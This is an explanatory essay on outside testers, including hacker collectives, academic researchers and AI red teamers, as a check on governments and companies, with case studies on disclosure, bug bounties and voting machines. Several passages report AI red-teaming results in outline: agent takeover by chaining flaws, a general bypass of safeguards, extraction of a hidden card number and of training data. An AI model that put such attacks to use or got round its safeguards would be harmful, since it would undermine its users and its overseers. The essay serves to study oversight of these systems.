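# Hackers and independent researchers as a check on government and company AI systems

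## Who the outside testers are and how a flaw becomes public

An outside tester is a person or group that examines a computer system without being employed or contracted by the organisation that makes or runs it. Outside testers have taken apart voting machines, studied government software and tested artificial intelligence (AI) products, and they have published what they found. They mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could let someone make a system do what it should not. The existence of a vulnerability does not show that anyone has used it, a distinction that headlines about voting machines often omit.

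### Testers, contractors and intruders

The best-known outside testers are hacker collectives, permanent groups of skilled volunteers who examine systems and publish their findings. The largest in Europe is the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a registered association in Germany with about 7,700 members. University security researchers do much the same work, but they have a laboratory and a professional reason to publish. Other testers work alone and have no institution to pay for a lawyer.

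Critics who audit algorithms or obtain source code often do so without breaking into any system. Goerzen and Coleman give two examples in *Hacking Security*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting system to hide housing advertisements from certain groups of people. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her collaborators reverse-engineered proprietary DNA-testing software used in criminal trials (they worked out how it operates from the finished product) and found that it was prone to false positives. Neither result is a security breach in the usual sense. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, illustrated the distinction in a 2019 lecture with a triangle whose small tip stood for technical security and whose broad base stood for "abuse", the harm people do with a product that is working normally.

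Trustworthiness research means testing an AI system for bias, harmful output and similar faults, rather than for breaches of computer security. In AI red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave to learn its weaknesses, and they can look for either kind of problem.

Companies also hire people to attack their own systems. These contracted testers have the same skills as outside testers, but the client decides what they look at, and Goerzen and Coleman note that faults in a product's basic design or business model generally fall outside the job. Some people do both kinds of work, so "outside tester" is better understood as a role than as a type of person. The hacker Mudge, for example, told US senators in 1998 that breaking into systems was his day job, while his group published flaws independently.

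Other people break into systems for gain or to leak what they find. Around 2010 AntiSec, an offshoot of the activist network Anonymous, took documents from governments and companies and released them to shame their owners. Such leakers expose an organisation's conduct, whereas outside testers expose flaws in its systems. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, recounts that hackers in the 1990s sorted themselves into white, grey and black hats according to how willing they were to work outside the law, and that the labels helped make some of them employable. Lawyers and companies now speak of good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and correct flaws and is designed to avoid harming others.

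### The Chaos Computer Club's bank robbery

The CCC dates its founding to a meeting in West Berlin in September 1981. Röhr (2013), in *Ursprünge und Entwicklung des Chaos Computer Clubs in den Achtziger Jahren*, writes that this meeting took place at the newspaper *taz* and that the club itself emerged in 1983 and 1984, when the film *WarGames* had made West German journalists interested in hackers.

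Its first famous act concerned Bildschirmtext (Btx), an online shopping and banking service that the West German post office launched in 1983. According to Borchers, in *40 years ago*, two members wrote to the post office and data-protection authorities in October 1984 about gaps in the system and offered a practical demonstration of "electronic bank robbery by appointment only". One of them, Wau Holland, repeated the warnings at a data-protection conference in early November, but the post office did not react.

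On the night of 16 November, the two men logged in with a Hamburg savings bank's credentials and used a small program to repeatedly open one of the club's pages, which charged 9.97 marks a visit. The program made 13,504 visits, so on paper the bank owed the club 134,634.88 marks.

How the club got the password is still disputed. Steffen Wernéry of the CCC said a fault in Btx had displayed the bank's identifier on the screen. Erik Danke, the post office's technical manager for the system, said somebody must have passed the credentials on. The source code that might settle the question disappeared in IBM's archives. If Danke was right, the stunt proved only that a stolen password works, which is much less than the club claimed. Either way, one of the club's complaints stands. The post office held subscribers responsible for everything done with their access codes, and the club had shown how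 large the bill could get overnight.

West Germany had no hacking law that covered the act. Borchers writes that the affair damaged Btx's reputation and slowed its growth for years, while the club became famous and held its first congress that winter.

### L0pht goes to the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht Heavy Industries, a collective from the Boston area, testified before a US Senate committee under their hacker names. Their claim that they could make the internet unusable for the entire country within thirty minutes got most of the attention. Other security experts thought such claims might be exaggerated, according to CBS News' *Hackers*.

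*Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), a hearing transcript from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, includes testimony from the hacker group L0pht on how software makers handled flaws. Mudge told the senators that makers often repaired a flaw only after L0pht went public, because ignoring it was cheaper. His colleague Weld Pond said some makers gave a private fix to customers who complained and didn't inform the others. Space Rogue contrasted this with Volkswagen, which had written to 8,500 car buyers after finding three faulty vehicles. The group thought software makers didn't do the same because nobody could hold them liable. It also objected to a law on mobile telephones that, Mudge argued, hindered "consumer watch groups, such as ourselves".

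The chairman, Fred Thompson, thanked the L0pht hackers for demonstrating that the emperor had no clothes. But the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1998) wrote in its own summary that L0pht had already taken its finding about the internet to the appropriate authorities and that "nothing has been done to remedy the problem". Two decades later, Tropeano (2019) judged in *Landmark Senate Hearings Exposed Risks and Threats That Are Still Being Confronted* that the response of government and industry had often been incomplete.

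### Full and coordinated disclosure

If makers repair only the flaws that have become public, a tester has a reason to publish immediately. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for a repair. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed or announced delay. People in security argued for years over which approach was better.

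In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued from history for publishing software flaws. Researchers at first sent details privately to the companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers then announced flaws without the details, the companies called the flaws "theoretical". The companies fixed them only once researchers published everything. Schneier's economic explanation is that a flaw mostly hurts users, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, which publication makes more pressing.

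Software companies often dismissed flaws as "theoretical". L0pht mocked this with its motto, "making the theoretical practical", and backed it up with a program that recovered Windows passwords in days, when experts had spoken of thousands of years. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond wrote that researchers who had no intention of publishing told him software makers treated them very differently from L0pht. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it makes the relevant comparison, between researchers who publish flaws and those who don't.

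*It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, by Microsoft's Scott Culp (2001), also cites evidence. Over the previous year, Code Red, Nimda and three other worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) had done billions of dollars of damage. Each exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and in some cases the worm's author had copied the published code down to the file names. This is a problem for Schneier, whose argument relies on attackers being able to find flaws on their own. Perhaps they can, but the people who wrote these worms evidently didn't need to.

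Repairs for these flaws had been available long before the worms struck, sometimes for a year, but few people had installed them. Culp took this as evidence that publicity does not make users protect themselves. It is also awkward for him, because it shows that delaying publication until a repair was ready would not have saved the infected machines. He wanted researchers not just to delay publishing exploit instructions but to stop altogether.

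A compromise was already forming in June 2000, when a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published a policy for dealings between the finder of a flaw and the software's maker. It left the finder to decide how much detail to publish. Practice varied, and ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* described how the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski gave Microsoft 24 hours' notice of a browser flaw before going public. Makers preferred the phrase "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft dropped it in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), hoping to end the argument. Under Microsoft's definition of coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, directly or through an intermediary, and the maker has a chance to offer a tested fix before details are published. Details can be published earlier if attacks are already under way.

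In its text, Microsoft asks for a "timely response" but sets no number of days, and much of the old dispute is still about that missing deadline. The usual limit today is 90 days, which Google's security team Project Zero popularised. After that, the finder may publish even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Schneier thought private reporting was a good idea only as long as researchers could still threaten full disclosure. A deadline preserves that threat and keeps the maker from controlling when the flaw becomes public.

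### Paying for flaws

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites reports of flaws within set limits and pays the finders. Fisher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* traces the idea to a 1983 magazine advertisement by the software firm Hunter & Ready, which few companies imitated, and then to Netscape, which in 1995 offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its browser. Mozilla followed in 2004. Katie Moussouris, who worked at Microsoft when Google opened its bounty in 2010, told Lawfare that very little had existed before then and that Microsoft had sworn it would never pay for bugs. Microsoft began to reconsider as Google's new browser quickly gained users.

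Bounties brought many hackers into a regular relationship with the companies they had been embarrassing. They also gave those companies a good deal of control, since the organisation that pays decides which systems count and what a flaw is worth. *Bounty Everything*, for which Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hunters, describes the work as piecework, paid by the bug on terms that vary between companies, without the security or access that employees have.

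Language models have recently strained both the bounty and the 90-day wait. On 1 October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because it had received a large number of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's other bounties continue.

The wait before publication assumes that the finder is probably the only person who has noticed the flaw. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, whose argument appears in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, thinks this is no longer true. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who works on open-source projects, raised a related worry on a mailing list for such projects, that maintainers who discuss a secret flaw with a public language model may be helping its next user to find it. Lucas Holt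 (2026) replied that immediate publication would still hurt small projects, and that although somebody with a model could find the same flaw, this does not mean anyone is looking. He expected a wait of only a few days, not 90. The former White House cybersecurity official Melissa Hathaway instead calls for governments, makers and infrastructure operators to handle disclosure as a coordinated national and international effort, in an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. This would presumably leave less of the timing to whoever found the flaw.

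### Four steps, and the ways in

Outside testing acts as a check on a government or company only if a tester gets access to the system, finds a flaw, publishes it, and gets a response from somebody with the power to act. That may be the system's maker, a public agency, a court or a legislature.

In an invented case, a city housing office ranks applicants for flats with a program that mistakenly puts everyone with two surnames at the bottom of the list. A local researcher suspects a fault, but any one failure in the sequence would leave those applicants where they are. If the vendor refuses to let her examine the program, she can't confirm her suspicion. If she gets access but tests it only on made-up applicants with one surname, she misses the fault and reports that the program works. If she finds the fault but a lawyer's letter scares her out of publishing, the applicants never learn of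 it. If she publishes but the office calls the fault theoretical, the local paper covers it for a day and the office changes nothing.

Access comes in several forms, and each tends to meet a different legal rule:

- A machine in hand, such as a second-hand voting machine, lets the tester open the case and study the software, but bypassing a technical lock on that software can fall under anti-circumvention law, in the United States Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.
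- Source code, the program as its authors wrote it, shows the most, and it usually comes wrapped in trade-secret claims or a confidentiality agreement.
- A live website runs on somebody else's computer, so testing it raises computer-crime law, which forbids access without permission.
- An ordinary user account, the usual way into an AI product, comes with terms of service, the contract a user accepts, which may forbid testing and allow the provider to close the account.

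It is unclear whether outsiders may test a website without asking its owner. The lawyer Jennifer Granick, whom Schneier quoted in 2007, observed that every visitor to a website relies on implied permission, since the internet could not work if people had to ask each time. She could not say whether that permission still covers a visitor who uses the site in a way that is possible but that its owner never intended, which is what most security testing of websites consists of.

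## Three views on who should test these systems

Lawyers can't say exactly how much testing outsiders may do without permission, and people in the field disagree about how much they should do. Hacker collectives and many academic researchers think that testing needs nobody's permission. Voting-machine makers, many election officials and most of the large AI companies want testers to ask first or wait for an invitation. Some scholars of auditing think the dispute over permission distracts from the bigger problem that nobody has to act on what testers find.

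### Testing without permission

The Chaos Computer Club's *Hacker Ethics* lists eight principles, six of which come from the journalist Steven Levy's 1984 book *Hackers*. Under these principles, access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, should be "unlimited and total". Hackers should mistrust authority, and others should judge them by what they do, regardless of their degrees or position. These principles are hard to reconcile with licensed testing, since a licence is a credential that an authority issues.

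One practical argument for free testing is that makers have little reason to look hard for flaws that mostly hurt users, as Schneier argued software flaws do, and even less reason to disclose them. Employees who look anyway can get into trouble. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google dismissed researchers from its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which turned out to be critical to the company's product plans. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

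Official testers have less to hide, but they can miss things too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-recognition software regularly for years without measuring whether it made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The size of the gap became clear only in 2019, after an outside audit called *Gender Shades* had raised the issue. The software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Nobody has suggested that NIST's staff were dishonest or incompetent, but they hadn't examined the question until outsiders with different concerns did.

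The public often can't see the official tests of AI products. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and their colleagues complain that companies advertise the safety of their systems based on in-house red teaming. The companies don't release evaluations that others could reproduce, so neither the government nor independent researchers can validate the results.

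Attackers look for flaws whether or not they have permission. In 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, formerly the White House's cybersecurity chief, told DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, that people would look for flaws in voting machines "whether we do it here publicly or not", according to the security news site Threatpost. Requiring permission therefore mainly restrains people who follow rules. Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues extend the argument to AI in a 2024 post for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that when a company closes the accounts of people who probe its model, honest researchers stop studying weaknesses that malicious users continue to exploit.

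They also argue that thousands of specialists around the world could help test AI systems, but the companies authorise only a small group that they have picked themselves. Independent testers had already found weaknesses that appeared in languages for which models have little training text. A company whose invited experts mostly work in English could easily overlook those weaknesses, while people who use the product in other languages would notice them.

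Another view is that people governed by a system are entitled to test it freely, however well its maker behaves, and that an operator's assurance is no substitute. A voter who distrusts a vote-counting machine can't switch to another, as a user can with a browser. German civil-society groups made a similar argument about the country's electronic patient record in an open letter, Humanistische Union's *Fünf Schritte zu mehr Vertrauen in die ePA*. They called public review by academics, civil-society groups and independent experts an important control, and credited outside scrutiny with preventing a data leak. They welcomed a start in pilot regions, provided that the operators first took extra measures against the known gaps.

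The problem with testing without permission is that the tester also decides what risks other people will run. Suppose the researcher who suspects the housing office's program gives up on the vendor and submits 200 made-up applicants, all with two surnames, through the office's live website. She learns what she wanted to know, but the office's waiting list now includes 200 people who don't exist, and its caseworkers spend a week separating them from the real families. If she had got into the database instead, she would have seen those families' incomes.

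The CCC learned something similar in the 1980s, when a few people from the hacker scene offered their know-how to the KGB. After intense discussions, the club increasingly saw intrusions into other people's systems as counterproductive. It added to Levy's list that hackers shouldn't litter other people's data, and that they should make public data available while protecting private data. These two principles are hard to reconcile with Levy's that access should be "unlimited and total". The club calls its eight principles guidelines and a basis for discussion, and it probably couldn't hold them all as strict rules.

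Defenders of free testing reply that someone should judge what testers do, but only afterwards. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers, provided they have kept the law and followed strict disclosure rules. The dispute about permission is then largely about timing. A company that judges testers in advance will tend to choose people with credentials, and may turn away an unknown student with a good idea. Judging afterwards lets the student in, but it comes too late to protect anyone whose data has already leaked.

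When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. Such a rule gives the company back much of the control that independent testing was supposed to remove.

The CCC's support for testing without permission is radical, but its approach to reporting flaws is fairly conventional. It helps people who have found a flaw report it through coordinated disclosure, in which the owner is notified before the flaw is published. The club does this because these people fear criminal complaints and lawsuits if they go to the owner alone, according to the notice for one of its talks in Calendify's *Hack, Make & Break*.

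### Testing by permission

At the same DEF CON in 2018, election officials set out their objections to uninvited testing. The organisers of its Voting Village, where visitors could examine election equipment, had brought in at least nine types of device and built replicas of six states' election websites, and visitors broke into much of what was there.

The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most US states, called the event a "pseudo-environment". It said visitors had unlimited physical access to machines, most of which were no longer in use, without any of the protections that surround a machine on election day. It also doubted that anyone could replicate the states' voter databases, many of which are custom-built. The manufacturer Election Systems & Software (ES&S) told its customers that hackers would certainly get inside a machine without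 trained poll workers, locks, seals or passwords to stop them. The company separately complained to DEF CON about making equipment available to "potential bad actors, foreign or otherwise".

Micah Evans, who worked on computer systems for Nevada's secretary of state, objected more narrowly to how the organisers had publicised children's hacking of the replica websites. He told them he was "asking for fairness" and said they should have made clear that the replicas were much less secure than the real sites.

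His objection is the best of these. Of the 39 children who tried, 35 succeeded after an adult had walked them through the basic technique. That is evidence about the replicas more than about Nevada. The association's claim that the machines were out of use is weaker, because the organisers said that most of the equipment was still in service. Locks and seals matter a great deal if an attack takes an hour with the case open, but less if a voter can carry it out in about five seconds, as Threatpost reported of an attack on an electronic poll book (the device that holds the list of registered voters).

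Officials didn't all share the association's view, either. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, one of the Village's founders, said more than 100 election officials had visited and had told the organisers how much they appreciated it. Harri Hursti, another founder, told critics that officials can't defend against flaws they don't know about. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection from ES&S, which was about who else was present.

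Unlike voting-machine makers, AI companies can't easily tell research from misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help somebody build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the company, which can't see the researcher's motives, receives a request that looks just like a dangerous one. Longpre and colleagues concede that making this distinction is the main challenge for their proposal, although they think independent third parties could manage it. A company that can't tell the two apart understandably prefers testers whose names it knows.

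A company can also give the experts it invites more time and access than other testers get. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared how companies had treated different kinds of testers. Invited experts had few limits on their time and sometimes worked on versions of a model without its safety guardrails. In two cases, testing continued for six or seven months before release. Members of the public and paid crowdworkers got about 30 to 50 minutes for a task. With so little time, they tended to go for whatever was easiest to break, so harder problems could go untested.

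The strongest evidence for testing by invitation comes from government testers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to their models, their training data and the classifiers that screen requests and answers, according to CyberScoop's 2025 article *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI also gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails and some of its internal safety guidance.

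The American testers found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws "useless" to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The testers combined the flaws with a known technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. At Anthropic, government testers found a general way around the safeguards that was serious enough that the company restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of just patching the hole.

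Nobody with an ordinary user account could have examined either company's safeguards that deeply. However, this information comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. It also supports outside scrutiny as much as it supports testing with permission. OpenAI's engineers dismissed a flaw as "theoretical", a mistake L0pht had mocked in the 1990s, and people from outside the company had to correct them.

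The US government has since asked for outside auditors at all the companies that signed its AI accord. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 for controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies promised only to aim to have a committee of each board meet and review compliance by the same day.

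The September accord had no such dates, and the promises are still voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Critics of requiring permission mainly object that whoever grants it can also refuse it, or limit the test until it can't reveal anything damaging. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates and commissioned an audit of its product. The auditors reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors asked.

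An organisation that insists on permission can also lose the reports it most wants. In heise online's *After security breach at D-Trust*, Linus Neumann, spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), said that the person who found a flaw at D-Trust, a German provider of electronic trust services, took it to the club because security researchers lack legal protection. After news came out that Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) had filed a criminal complaint against the researcher Lilith Wittmann, the CCC announced that it would stop reporting flaws in the party's systems "in order to avoid legal disputes". According to the Berliner Zeitung, the party's managing director then apologised to Wittmann and withdrew the complaint.

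One reply is that the maker doesn't have to choose the testers. A government institute has its own staff and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. But the two institutes are a fragile check on companies and governments, because they need the continued support of both. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access voluntarily, and governments change their minds. In 2025, both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and CyberScoop reported that some experts wondered whether safety was still much of a priority for the two governments.

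### Finding flaws is not accountability

Even if every capable tester had access, someone would still have to act on what they found. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked at six cases of AI red teaming from 2023 and earlier, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The testers found problematic behaviour in every case, but no company decided against releasing the model as a result.

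Examples of the harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases, and the testers published everything in only one of those, releasing 38,961 attacks. Companies followed no common standard for describing fixes, so it was often hard to tell whether they had dealt with a problem. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

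No test in the six cases stopped a release, but this is weak evidence against testing. The sample is small and comes from public reports, and a company that shelved a model after a bad test would be unlikely to publish a report about it. A test can also do a lot of good without stopping a release, as when Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards. Feffer and colleagues argue, independently of these cases, that in-house testers may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to sell the product. External testers are freer to recommend it, but they usually have no power to block a release themselves.

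Outside researchers who published their findings weren't much more successful. Developers said little publicly about papers on breaking AI safeguards, and most of the weaknesses persisted. Feffer and colleagues cite one rare exception, in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal pieces of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, but OpenAI made changes only after publication. It made the attack less likely to work and also changed its terms of use to forbid it, so anyone who tried the attack to check the fix would be in breach of contract.

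Testers don't agree on what to look for. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of 104 research papers dealt only with harms people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms nobody would defend, such as leaking private information. They think research should shift towards the second group. Their sorting is open to dispute, since they put questions about bomb-making in the first group, arguing that the information is easy to find and the context matters.

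The largest public test of the period shows both the strengths and limits of red teaming. In August 2023, eight organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, let visitors to DEF CON test their language models. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), published by the research institute Data & Society, reports that more than 2,200 people worked on 21 set tasks in 50-minute slots. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as showing a real weakness.

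The most popular task was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand submissions succeeded. Success was easy to judge because the model either revealed the number or didn't. Friedler and colleagues think red teaming works well for flaws of this sort but badly for questions like whether a system is fair, because people who disagree about fairness will disagree about whether the tester has found anything. The organisers had also fixed the tasks in advance, so participants couldn't find kinds of failure that the organisers hadn't thought of. Some participants said that this wasn't red teaming at all.

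Friedler and colleagues add that, before a test begins, the organisation should have a plan and the people and money to fix the flaws it finds. If the system is already in use, the organisation should also offer some redress to anyone the system has harmed. Otherwise, finding flaws isn't useful. They also warn against treating a test as a seal of approval. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why: a test can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't show that there are none.

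Some professional testers are nearly as cautious. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's in-house testers acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming efforts work, and say that many questions about how to run them remain open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models, and that red teaming is only a small part of the set of tools developers need. None of these critics wants to give up red teaming. Data & Society's own follow-up, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), still calls it an early and promising approach.

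A company can even use a competent test as advertising. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, announced that its product was "100% accurate" across all demographic groups when tested by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) method. Raji and colleagues note that the test did not examine how the company had collected its photos of faces, for which it faced legal action in several places.

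Raji and colleagues looked to other industries for a better arrangement. They compared 13 systems of audit and inspection, covering things as different as children's toys, company accounts and nursing homes, and they reviewed research on what makes audits accurate. Much of it concerns who picks and pays the auditor:

- In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool of government-distributed money paid them than when the firms they inspected did.
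- Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that has failed their car.
- Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.
- Financial auditors did poorer work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later.

Judged by this research, the auditors that the six AI companies have promised to hire by 31 December start from a weak position, because each company will be its own auditor's client. They may still do good work. Companies also hire the auditors who check their accounts, and investors rely on those accounts every day. But financial auditors in the United States have their own regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose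 auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company.

Raji and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI. It could set standards, decide whether auditors must rotate, and discipline those who break the rules. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them. They also want a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that auditors know where to look first. All 13 systems give inspectors access to some confidential information, and Raji and colleagues regard the lack of access as the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They don't think trade secrets are a good reason to refuse it. NIST, for example, tests face-recognition software through an interface while the companies run their own models, so it can measure performance without being given the software.

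They propose a middle course on publication, in which auditors would file every report in a register that would publish at least a summary or show it to people with a good reason to ask. Their precedent is the PCAOB, which inspects auditing firms and keeps certain defects confidential if the firm repairs them within 12 months. This is much like coordinated disclosure, except that a public body sets the deadline. Auditors would also repeat their audits. Repeated audits of Facebook showed that it was still discriminating against minority users in the delivery of job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

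One fair objection is that such a system could become an expensive routine, and Raji and colleagues supply some of the evidence themselves. Public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. Very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes without thinking. When cities introduced restaurant grades, inspectors spent time on grading that they could have spent on more serious hazards.

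The history of AI auditing is also awkward for them. NIST, an official tester with clear procedures, missed the gap in face recognition. The journalists, academics and campaigners who found such problems had no accreditation. By Raji and colleagues' own account, this work led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of several systems. Someone who already distrusts officials might conclude that the informal arrangement works fairly well, and that a board would mainly give companies a list of approved people to deal with.

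Raji and colleagues answer that the informal successes took extraordinary effort. Fair-housing groups and others, represented by the ACLU, had to win access to Facebook's advertising system through a legal settlement before they could study it for discrimination. Few tenants' associations could do the same. Raji and colleagues therefore want the board to accredit journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics. They prefer accreditation to a compulsory licence because research on other professions suggests that licensing reduces the number of people who do the work, with mixed effects on quality.

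They leave open whether any of this should happen through legislation, regulation or the industry's own rules. They also concede that the parts may depend on each other, so access might be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent. This makes the proposal harder to try piece by piece, and AI companies have so far mostly adopted the easier pieces.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of this dispute is about values, and evidence won't settle it. Someone who believes that voters are entitled to inspect the machine that counts their votes will still believe it if every inspection finds no faults. But each side also makes factual claims that could turn out to be wrong.

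The three views differ partly on what outsiders find. A rule requiring permission to test does the public little harm if uninvited testers mostly rediscover what official testers already know, but a great deal if they regularly find serious flaws that the official testers missed. How governments and companies respond to published findings matters just as much, because a long record of ignored findings would support Raji and Feffer, whoever had done the testing.

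Publication could also do harm by teaching attackers a method, or by convincing voters that someone rigged an election when researchers had shown only that a machine had a weakness. ES&S and the secretaries of state would have a much better case if this happened often.

The effect of the law is harder to measure because researchers who decide against a test usually leave no record of that decision. A safe harbor, a promise that good-faith researchers won't be sued, be prosecuted or lose their accounts, would help if fear is holding them back. It would do much less for researchers who can't get hold of the machine, or who publish careful reports that nobody is obliged to read.

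## Did outsiders find what official testing missed? Voting machines

Voting machines allow a fairly direct comparison of outside and official testers, because both have examined the same equipment. A model normally needs official approval before it can be used in an election. Outsiders have repeatedly obtained approved models, or their software, and published what they found.

Most of the early studies examined direct recording electronic (DRE) machines, which store votes in memory. If a DRE machine prints no ballots, nobody can hold a meaningful recount, and voters depend entirely on its software.

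### Diebold's code and Diebold's machine

The first major study examined leaked source code for the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen voting machine made by the American company Diebold. The campaigner Bev Harris had announced that the code was on the internet. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2003) read nearly 50,000 lines of it for *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*. At the time, 37 states used Diebold's voting systems.

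They judged the code "far below even the most minimal security standards" that apply elsewhere. A voter with a forged smartcard could vote any number of times without the machine detecting it. The same weakness let a voter see partial results or end the election early. Poll workers could alter votes and work out who had cast them. The programmers had left out encryption in places where it was obviously needed and misused it in others.

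The machine was officially certified, but the certifiers had published none of their analysis, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the official testers had looked for these flaws and missed them or had never looked.

Kohno and colleagues had only an April 2002 version of the voting terminal's code. They hadn't seen the software that added up the results, and they had to make assumptions about how officials ran elections. Maryland and Ohio then hired firms to do their own reviews. One of Maryland's contractors, RABA, held a mock election in which its testers voted more than once and tricked voters into choosing the wrong candidates.

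Kohno and colleagues exaggerate a little when they write that the states' reviews supported their findings. Ohio's contractor, Compuware, could not reproduce the flaws, although it didn't rule them out. The reviewers also disagreed with the researchers about how much the flaws mattered and what to do about them.

Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), three computer scientists advising California, explain in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* that official laboratories had not thoroughly tested a set of small programs that ran on two Diebold voting machines, though they had reviewed the rest of the code. California commissioned their analysis partly for that reason and partly because somebody had demonstrated vulnerabilities in one of the machines.

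Later that year a team at Princeton University got a complete AccuVote-TS from a private party. Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, reported that someone who had the machine or its memory card for about a minute could install software that moved votes from one candidate to another. The software would also rewrite the machine's logs and counters to match, so a careful examination afterwards would find nothing wrong. They built a working version and a virus that spread between machines on the memory cards election workers used.

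Kohno and colleagues had already described several of the attacks from the code alone, and the Finnish researcher Harri Hursti had found ways to replace the machine's software. The Princeton team showed that the attacks worked on real equipment and that one infected machine could compromise many others.

Getting physical access to the machines was easier than it sounds. They all opened with the same key by default, a type also used for office furniture and hotel minibars. Poll workers took machines home the night before an election, a widespread practice known as "sleepovers".

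The National Association of State Election Directors had certified the software that the Princeton team studied. The United States called its test laboratories "independent testing authorities", but Feldman and colleagues considered "independent" a misnomer, because the manufacturers paid the laboratories and received their reports. Diebold had newer software by then, which may have fixed some of the problems. Fixing others required new hardware, and more than 33,000 of the machines were in service.

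The team studied a Diebold machine because that was the one it could get. The study is therefore poor evidence that Diebold's machines were worse than its competitors'.

### The Dutch campaign against Nedap

In 2006 about 90% of Dutch voters used the ES3B, a DRE machine from the Dutch company Nedap. That summer the hacker Rop Gonggrijp and other computer experts founded the campaign We Do Not Trust Voting Computers. They started with freedom-of-information requests. The documents they obtained revealed several security flaws and showed how much of the election process the government had outsourced to its suppliers, according to *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands* by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad.

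The campaign couldn't get the source code this way because the manufacturer owned it, but it could get machines. One municipality lent it an ES3B in August, and another sold it two more in September. Jan Groenendaal, whose company wrote the software, had said he would like to see proof that his machine could play chess, so the campaigners made one play, though they admitted it didn't play very well.

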